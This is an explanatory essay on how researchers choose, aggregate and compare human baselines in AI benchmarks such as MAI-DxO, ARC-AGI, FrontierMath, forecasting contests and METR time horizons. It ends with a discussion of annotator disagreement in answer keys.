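These are good reasons for keeping physicians off the open web. If a physician had found the case report, the score would have measured skill at searching. Microsoft faced a similar problem with the AI, since the cases might have been in a model's training data. The researchers hid the 56 recent cases from the development team, and most of these were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases.

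These reasons give less support for banning textbooks, which do not contain the answer to a particular patient's case. Measuring unaided ability is a legitimate aim, but a ban on references does not affect people and AI systems equally. A language model can still use what it learned from a vast amount of medical writing during training. Part of a physician's skill is knowing where to look things up, and the ban prevents them from using it.

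The instructions may also have lowered the human score. The researchers set no time limit but asked physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so asking them to solve fewer cases more thoroughly might have raised the score.

The *Science* study tested generalists with and without references. They got 22% of the cases right without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also gives the 36% figure. If the physicians in the two conditions were comparable, references raised their score by 14 points and cut the system's lead from 61 points to 47. If some of them came across the published cases while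 searching, the 36% is too high and the true lead is larger than 47 points.

Each condition answers a different question:

| What physicians can use | Physicians' score | MAI-DxO's score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own knowledge | 22% | 83% | How well do generalists diagnose hard cases unaided? |
| Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% | Does the system beat a generalist who looks things up? |
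| Specialists and colleagues | no figure | 83% | Does the system beat the hospital team that would normally handle the case? |

A rural clinic with one doctor and an internet connection would learn most from the second row. A large hospital needs the third row, because generalists usually refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this in the preprint and asked whether AI systems should compete with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. Because there is no score for teams, the evidence supports the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses these cases better than generalists, with or without references, but not the claim that it outperforms hospital teams.

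The journal picks cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients is healthy, so the test cannot measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. In a separate test on records of American emergency admissions, 박 reports, physicians scored 47% and the system 80%. The 33-point lead was smaller than in the first test but still large. Microsoft has also begun a study with patients in the emergency department and wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

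## How many people's results become one number

After choosing the people and the conditions, researchers still need a rule for combining the results. Some evaluators use more than one rule within a test. SuperGLUE, for example, used both majority votes and an average.

The rules can give very different baselines even when everyone is equally good. Suppose ten people each try 100 puzzles, and each person has a 45% chance of solving each puzzle, whatever the others do.

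| Aggregation rule | Human baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45% | how a person picked at random does, on average |
| Median | 45% | how the middle person does |
| Best person | about 53% | how the top scorer in this panel did |
| Majority (at least six of ten) | 26% | how many puzzles most people solve |
| Solved by at least two | 97.7% | how many puzzles a few people can solve |
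| Solved by anyone | 99.7% | how many puzzles are possible for somebody |

The 97.7% is 100% minus the probability that all ten people fail (0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.25%) and the probability that exactly one succeeds (10 × 0.45 × 0.55⁹ ≈ 2.07%). Much harder puzzles can also pass. If each person has only a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of ten will solve it 62% of the time, and if each has a 10% chance, at least two will solve it 26% of the time.

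Everyone in this example is equally skilled, so the best person's 53% is purely luck. Among 100 such people, the top score would be over 57%. The "solved by anyone" score also tends to rise as more people join, but the mean does not. The top score and the "solved by anyone" score are therefore not very informative unless researchers report the size of the panel.

The majority figure is below the mean because each person is more likely to fail than to succeed. An actual vote could do better than 26% if people gave different wrong answers, because the right answer might then win with only three or four votes. The table doesn't include a pooled team, in which people confer and hand in one answer. Its score depends on whether the person who is right can convince the others.

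### Average scores and best scores

BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of 204 language and reasoning tasks, came with two human baselines, one for the average rater and one for the best. Later writers did not always distinguish between them. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-4 as similar to or better than "the human" on 17 of 23 tasks in a harder subset, without specifying which baseline it means. Even an average of the best scores would not describe a real person if a different rater scored highest on each task.

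The gap between such baselines can be large. In 2019, the researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 800 public puzzles to 1,729 online workers, typically five puzzles each. About ten people tried each puzzle. These are the results on the harder half:

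| Tries allowed | Average person | Solved by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

LeGris and colleagues label the last column "best", but no individual could have scored 98.8%, because nobody saw all the puzzles. About a quarter of the participants on this half quit early. Counting all their missing puzzles as failures would lower the three-try average to 55.9%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 68.9%. Even that 13-point range is much narrower than the 35-point gap between the two columns.

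These differences became important in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC-AGI-2* that the 88% result surpassed the "nominal human baseline". It was well above the average online worker's score (on different puzzles), but below the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who originally tested the private puzzles.

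### The "human panel" on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard of AI scores. The leaderboard also lists a human panel, at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The second figure is higher, even though ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for people, because the 98% is one person's score and the 100% results from a rule for choosing puzzles.

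For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. It paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle could go into the test only if at least two people had solved it within two tries. (About a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid, and for those, solving one grid was enough.) This rule guaranteed the human panel's score of 100%.

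Chollet and colleagues do report averages. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including those from puzzles that the foundation later rejected. For the puzzles it kept, the figure was 66%, or 75% when averaged puzzle by puzzle. But these last two figures include a public training set, where the foundation put the puzzles that most people found easy. For its leaderboard, the foundation scores AI systems on 120 harder "semi-private" puzzles, which it keeps off the internet but shows to AI companies' models during testing.

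A chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper shows how many people solved each puzzle. The average for the semi-private set is about 4.8. Nine or ten people typically tried each puzzle, so the average person solved about 53% (4.8 / 9) or 48% (4.8 / 10) of the puzzles they tried. This estimate could be off in either direction. The foundation counted any look at a puzzle lasting more than five seconds as an attempt, and people had an incentive to skip hard puzzles because they earned $5 per solution in a fixed 90 minutes. Both lower the estimate. Dropping the puzzles that fewer than two people solved raises it, for the same reason that the filter in *Humanity's First Exam* did.

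An AI system that scored 60% on the semi-private puzzles would thus be somewhat above the average participant and 40 points below the "human panel". Systems didn't stay in this range for long. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both earlier tests as effectively saturated.

### Who can solve ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, then complete a series of increasingly difficult levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, sets the same kind of threshold as before. A game qualifies if at least two of about ten people complete every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and reworked games that missed the threshold.

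ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the test "100% solvable by humans" and gives the results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and completed them 145 times. The same data support several other figures:

| Aggregation rule | Result on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Games that at least two players solved | 100% |
| Average solve rate per game | 45% |
| Plays that ended in a full solution | 42% |
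| Games that more than half of the players solved | 24% |
| Games that every player solved | 4% |

The 45% and 42% differ because 54 of the 342 plays were of a single game, which only 15 people solved. Success also varied a lot between games. All ten people who played the easiest game solved it, while two of 14 solved one of the hardest. If 45% of people can solve a game, a panel of ten will nearly always include at least two who do, as in the example at the start of this section. Such a game can fairly be called "solvable by humans", even though a typical person is more likely to fail than to solve it.

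People probably solve a smaller share of the private games, on which the foundation scores AI systems, because those games are harder than the public ones. On the other hand, a player who cleared seven of eight levels counts as a failure here. The foundation also asked people to stop after about 20 minutes on a game, and some of them would have finished with more time.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems

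The foundation scores AI systems by a different measure, which takes account of how many actions they need. For each level that the system completes, it divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the system used, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% on the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that get through a level by trying everything. Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as the human baseline would get half the credit. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total.

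At launch, the foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that leading AI models scored below 1%. The Decoder cautioned that the two numbers are not on the same scale. The forum post *momom2's shortform* called the comparison "basically p-hacking" (manipulating an analysis until it gives the desired result). It argued that people get 100% by definition, no matter how many of them fail, while the squared score penalizes any system that falls short of the human baseline.

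The complaint about the comparison is right, but the scoring rule did not create the gap between people and models. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level a system completes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. The best launch score in the technical paper is 0.5%, so that model completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance. People finished entire games on 42% of their attempts, though on the easier public set. In March 2026, it would have been true and more informative to report that the average person was far ahead of the models.

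### From the second-best player to the median

The formula's human baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. According to The Decoder, the foundation left out the top player to exclude freak performances. Later in 2026 it switched to the median player on each level.

ARC Prize's main reason was the effect of luck. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. When the baseline is one of the fastest runs, such a choice can largely determine the score. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a system that does very well on most levels can make up for a level it finishes slowly. The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

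The choice of baseline player can greatly change an AI system's score on a single level. Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 12, 20, 30 and 60 actions, and the system takes 24. The system scores (12/24)² = 25% against the second-best player and (20/24)² = 69% against the median player.

Yet ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by only 0.5 percentage points, for both people and AI systems. The small gain makes sense for the AI systems of the time, because they failed to complete most levels and would score zero on those levels under any baseline. It is more surprising for people, because a typical player's score should rise considerably when the baseline drops from the second-best result to the median. ARC Prize doesn't show the calculation.

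The new baseline is also less typical of people than the word "median" suggests, because it covers only the players who completed the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains that the baseline is the third-fastest player if four or five people complete a level. By the same rule, it is the second-fastest if two or three do, as it was under the old rule. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, so that level's baseline did not change. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players reached the end, so the median player among everyone who tried would not have finished.

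### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since nearly reached the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9% in the other harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. In that second harness, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

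Astra's 99.9% score means that it completed practically everything and usually needed fewer actions than the middle player among those who succeeded. Since the average person fails more than half of even the easier public games, Astra is well above the average person at this task. Because of its caps, the score can't show whether Astra beats the best people. That would require comparing Astra's action counts with the fewest actions any first-time player needed on each level, which the foundation also records.

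Astra's 62.7% is harder to compare with human performance. A system's score can't exceed the share of levels it completes, weighted by importance, and a person's score would have the same limit. ARC Prize lists how far every player got in five public games that had exactly ten players each. The average player completed about 67% of the levels by weight, so the average human score on those games would be at most about 67%, and lower if players also wasted actions. Astra scored 62.7% on harder games, so in the standard harness it was probably at least about as good as the average person, though clearly short of what the foundation calls 100%.

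Claims about efficiency can also leave out an AI system's failures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports "super-human action efficiency" for an agent that used a median of 23% fewer actions than the human baseline. That figure covers only the levels the agent completed, 143 of the 183 in the public games. Its overall score, which includes the other 40 levels, was 59.4%.

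### Eight teams of mathematicians

Pooling people's results after a contest can turn an AI win into a loss. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* describes a contest the organisation held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025 to get a human baseline. About 40 specialists and exceptional undergraduates formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet, but not generative AI.

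Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares the teams with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that solved 22% of the problems.

| Human baseline | Score | Margin of o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | +3 |
| Strongest teams | about 26% | −4 |
| Solved by any team | 35% | −13 |

The model's lead over the average team is less than one problem out of 23, which Epoch AI sensibly treats as a rough tie. Epoch AI also argues that the average is a little unfair to people, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it corrects for this, but it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one.

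Giving a model more attempts raises its score by about as much as pooling teams raises the human score. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a larger part of FrontierMath with one run. With eight runs, it solved 43% at least once, and with 32 runs, 46%. The 14-point rise from one run to eight is close to the 16 points that people gained from pooling eight teams. It is reasonable to count a problem as solved if any team or any run solves it, provided that the same rule applies to both people and models.

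Epoch AI put the fairest human score on the competition problems at 20% to 30%. It then estimated how the teams would have done on the whole benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty, and got 30% for the average team and 52% for the pool. It rightly put little trust in this method, since the same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark.

The choice between these baselines no longer matters for the best AI systems, because no way of combining the eight teams' results would put the teams ahead. Epoch AI's *AI in math* showed GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, a set of problems harder than any the teams faced. The teams were strong mathematicians but had only an afternoon,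 so their results don't show what the world's best specialists could do in months.

### Forecasters alone and in teams

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. In September, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP noted in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won it before. But in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on a different set of questions, and the professionals did very slightly better.

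The Cup ranks individual entrants, so it shows how the best performers in a large field did. Such rankings can be unstable near the top. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the standings on 20 August, with a bot first and people second and third. Wilson's comparison instead pools each side into a team. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of the members' probabilities, so one extreme forecast has little effect.

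The professional team led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 93% of the time, so this was a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

People did better in the individual ranking. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, and nine of ten had done so in spring, even though the teams were already nearly level. One possible explanation is that pooling helps the bots more, because their mistakes are more varied and the median can cancel them out. In spring, the top bot alone was 4.51 points behind the professional team, while the ten-bot team was 1.25 points behind. But Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the team comparison.

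Adding members to a team doesn't always improve its score. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the team fell 12.08 points behind the professionals. A median falls if most of the newcomers are bad at the task, whereas a "solved by anyone" score can't fall when someone joins the panel.

Percentiles depend on who else is in the ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who forecast on most of the questions, which is below the middle. The second comparison is the better guide to skill, because many entrants make only a few forecasts and have little chance of a high total.

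On another test, ForecastBench, a pooled human baseline makes the AI result more impressive. The test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A reader of an earlier update from the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had objected that it compared a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. If the July comparison worked the same way, a system that ties with the crowd is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

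Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim, saying that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and concedes that its sample is small. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says instead that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The team results and ForecastBench fit "equal" and the Cup fits "beat", but people took the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking for the same summer.

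## Measuring AI by how long people take

The comparisons so far have been between people's scores on a test and an AI system's. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, instead times people to establish how long a task is, then works out how long a task can get before an AI system fails half the time. Because people's times set the scale, a slower group of people would make every AI system look better.

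METR calls the result a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A system with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person eight hours. The eight hours refer to the person's working time, and systems usually finish much faster.

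### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

The original method had five steps.

1. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the test-taker picks which of four files probably contains a password. In one that takes eight hours, the test-taker speeds up a program for testing trading strategies.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average tried most of the longer tasks, with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR's own staff did the tasks that take less than a minute.
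3. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. To get the geometric mean of three times, one multiplies them and takes the cube root, so times of 2, 3 and 9 hours give 3.8 hours.
4. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure.
5. METR fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.

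The curve has this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The curve predicts success on a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

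A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

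### How far the times differ

Skilled people who finish the same task can take very different times. In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length, which is the geometric mean of the times many such people would take. When METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates its length. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

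Statisticians describe this kind of spread by the standard deviation of the logarithm of time. METR put it at 0.78 for one person and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate. With three independent people, the standard deviation of their mean is 0.78 / √3 = 0.45. For a task with a true length of four hours, the figures work out as follows:

| Source of the task's length | Standard deviation (log) | Middle 80% of results |
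|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.78 | 1.5 to 10.9 hours |
| Geometric mean of three people | 0.45 | 2.2 to 7.1 hours |
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 1.0 to 15.4 hours |

Averaging reduces only errors that differ from person to person. If all three people are new to a piece of software and each lose an hour learning it, their mean time still includes that hour.

Estimated times are concentrated among the longest tasks, where they do the most harm. In the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of about eight hours or more have measured times.

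### Why noise favours the strongest systems

Errors in task length don't cancel out for the strongest AI systems, even though a researcher can rate a task too short as easily as too long. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take four hours and 20 that really take 16, and researchers have estimated every length with the spread given above. About nine of the four-hour tasks and ten of the 16-hour tasks would get a rating of 16 hours or more. An AI system that can do every four-hour task but no 16-hour task would solve nearly half of the tasks rated at 16 hours or more.

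The other ten 16-hour tasks would have ratings below 16 hours, and the system would fail them. The system would look less reliable on shorter tasks than it is, so the same noise that raises the 50% horizon tends to lower the 80% horizon. A weaker system has its 50% point in the middle of the range, where tasks rated too long and tasks rated too short roughly balance. METR found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

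METR can't remove the noise from its data, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more, measuring how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With the standard curve, this lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR roughly estimates a 30% reduction for the strongest models of the time, but it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The method is shaky because it extrapolates into a range with no data. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

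In a simpler check that gave a smaller correction, METR treated every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated times can't fully explain the long horizons.

### Failed attempts and familiar code

METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the 286 successful attempts out of about 460. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them more than six hours. Leaving such people out makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates the AI horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

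Kwa and colleagues discarded failures because many people failed when they lacked the right expertise or got bored or interrupted. Such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for an AI system. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task that paid better. Even so, Kwa and colleagues expect that they underestimated how long the longest tasks take, which people often failed more than half the time.

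The choice of average makes a smaller difference. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make estimated task lengths about 25% longer, because a few very slow people pull it up. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person needs. The arithmetic mean is better for a company estimating how many hours of wages an AI system could save, because the company pays its slow workers too.

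Familiarity with the work matters far more than either choice. Kwa and colleagues took a few real issues from METR's own code and timed both the people who maintain it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The lowest ratio understates the gap, because the contractor's work in that case still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

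On another issue, a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor needed 93. OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, averaged zero over eight attempts. That score would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons correspond better to the work of someone new to a project. A company can therefore read an eight-hour horizon as roughly a day's work for a new contractor, but its own experienced staff might do the same work in an hour.

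That ratio comes from four issues. The gap should be smaller on METR's regular tasks, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. The test-takers were also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times.

### A time horizon for people

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the human test-takers and found a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. On tasks much longer than 1.5 hours, people failed more often than they succeeded.

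Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, had overtaken skilled professionals by August 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, for the same reasons that led them to discard the failures. For example, someone who abandons a task to earn more on another might still have been able to do it.

The low figure does show that the usual reading of time horizons leaves out how often people fail. A system that completes half of all eight-hour tasks might be much less reliable than people at that length, or it might be more reliable. One proposal is to find the task length at which the AI and human success curves cross. The system is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

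If the logarithm of the odds of success is a − b × log₂(t), with t in minutes, the curves cross where

log₂(t) = (a for the AI − a for people) / (b for the AI − b for people)

For the people METR tested, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39; for GPT-5, they are 4.1 and 0.58. The two are equally reliable when the base-2 logarithm of task length in minutes is 1.55 / 0.19 ≈ 8.2, which is between four and five hours (269 minutes with unrounded values). GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's test-takers on tasks up to about four and a half hours long, nearly twice its 50% horizon.

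The crossing point becomes unstable when the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The crossing point also depends heavily on how hard people tried. On METR's curve, people have a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. The last column below is based on the assumption that better-motivated people would complete half of such tasks.

| AI system | Crossing with the people METR tested | Crossing with better-motivated people |
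|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7.3 hours | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | more than 800,000 years | 36 minutes |

The first result for Claude Opus 4.5 means only that it matched or beat METR's test-takers at every task length in the suite. If people had tried harder, they might have beaten it on everything longer than 36 minutes. The ranking of the two systems also reverses. Nobody has measured how better-motivated people perform, so we can't tell from the data whether either system was better than a skilled professional who wanted to finish.

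### Witkin's objections and the trend

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the errors in METR's human data are too many and too tangled for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people it found through its employees' professional networks. These people had little background on the tasks, and on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

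Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded them for being slow, but METR's bonuses weaken this argument. By Witkin's own account, one bonus for success was half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task. Someone paid $75 an hour would therefore get a $150 bonus for succeeding at a task that takes people four hours on average. They would earn $450 in total if they finished in four hours, or $112.50 an hour, and $600 if they took six hours, or $100 an hour. Working slowly would earn them more only if they had no other task to move on to, and Kwa and colleagues describe contractors moving on to other tasks.

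Many people defend METR's graph by arguing that if every task length is too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI systems will be able to do a month's work, and calculated that halving every horizon would delay that date by only about seven months. Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Experts might be only slightly faster than METR's test-takers on a one-minute task but many times faster on a ten-hour one. The true growth would then be slower than the graph shows.

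Witkin writes that METR did not comment before the article was published, but Kwa addressed the same point in the January post for METR. Kwa argued that because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much. The arithmetic supports this. If METR's lengths are right for the shortest tasks but gradually become too long, until the longest are ten times too long, the true range is a factor of 1,000. That range contains three quarters as many doublings, so a doubling time of seven months becomes a little over nine. Forecasts would move later, but growth would still be very fast.

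The defence is weaker for recent, shorter stretches of the trend. If horizons appear to rise from one hour to ten, but the ten-hour tasks really take people five hours, the true rise is fivefold and the doubling time is 43% longer than it appeared. Kwa passed on a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks lack measured human times.

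ErnestScribbler tested much of this in November 2026 by carrying the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not check with the available data whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look too short and growth too slow, the opposite of what Witkin suspects.

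Witkin is therefore right that a horizon of, say, five hours doesn't describe humans in general. But that doesn't make the graph worthless as evidence, because horizons rose from seconds to hours between 2019 and 2025, and no plausible error in timing people could produce so large a rise.

### The newest measurements

By early 2026, the best models had nearly saturated even METR's expanded task suite, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks are guesses. The interval leaves out the uncertainty in those times. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite,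 so it cannot rank models as strong as those of late 2026.

METR published new results in November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

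Longer tasks make it possible to rank the strongest systems again, because a test can separate two systems only if at least one of them sometimes fails. But Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. If researchers estimate the length of weeks-long tasks no better than they did for hours-long ones, a task that truly takes 40 hours could easily be rated anywhere from 10 to 150 hours. Averaging over many tasks reduces the random error, but not a shared tendency to guess too high. A small difference between two leading models' horizons is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

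A comparison with people is more reliable. If Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, or even only 20, it completes more than half of 16-hour tasks. The people METR originally tested had a 22% chance of completing a task that long, and the better-motivated people imagined above had a 50% chance, so Astra probably does better than both groups. It might not do better than people who could complete 80% of such tasks.

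All of this applies to tasks whose results can be checked. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another exercise, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result can be expressed in hours of human work, since spending twice as long on an argument doesn't necessarily lead a person to judge it better.

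## When the answer key comes from people who disagree

Code can be checked by running tests, but many other tasks have no such check. To decide whether a comment is sexist or a summary is faithful to its source, researchers usually ask several annotators and combine their judgments into an answer key. They then score AI systems and people against that key as if every answer in it were a fact.

### From several labels to one answer

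Most researchers take a majority vote, which discards the size of the majority. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) points out that a comment gets the same label whether two of three annotators call it sexist or all three do.

A vote also discards information about who was in the minority. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,120 tweets about Brexit that six people checked for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in Britain, and the other three were a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group saw none. Each of these tweets was a three-to-three tie, and ties got a random label in the answer key.

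A common alternative is adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the disputed items or a senior colleague settles them. This catches many slips, but the key reflects the adjudicator's view and usually doesn't record how many annotators disagreed with it. Researchers can also let an expert override the other annotators on every item. That makes sense when the right answer depends on expertise, but then nobody checks the expert's work for mistakes.

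Some researchers drop the disputed items. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an Algerian dataset whose makers kept only the comments on which all three annotators agreed. A high score against such a key is weak evidence that a system can handle hard cases. In another dataset, only one person labelled each tweet, so we can't tell where raters would have disagreed.

### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

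In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied disagreement among annotators in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, they found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it. If annotators disagreed only by mistake, each item would have one dominant answer and a few stray labels, however many people took part. In 2022, Barbara Plank described disagreement that noise cannot explain as "human label variation", which affects how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them.

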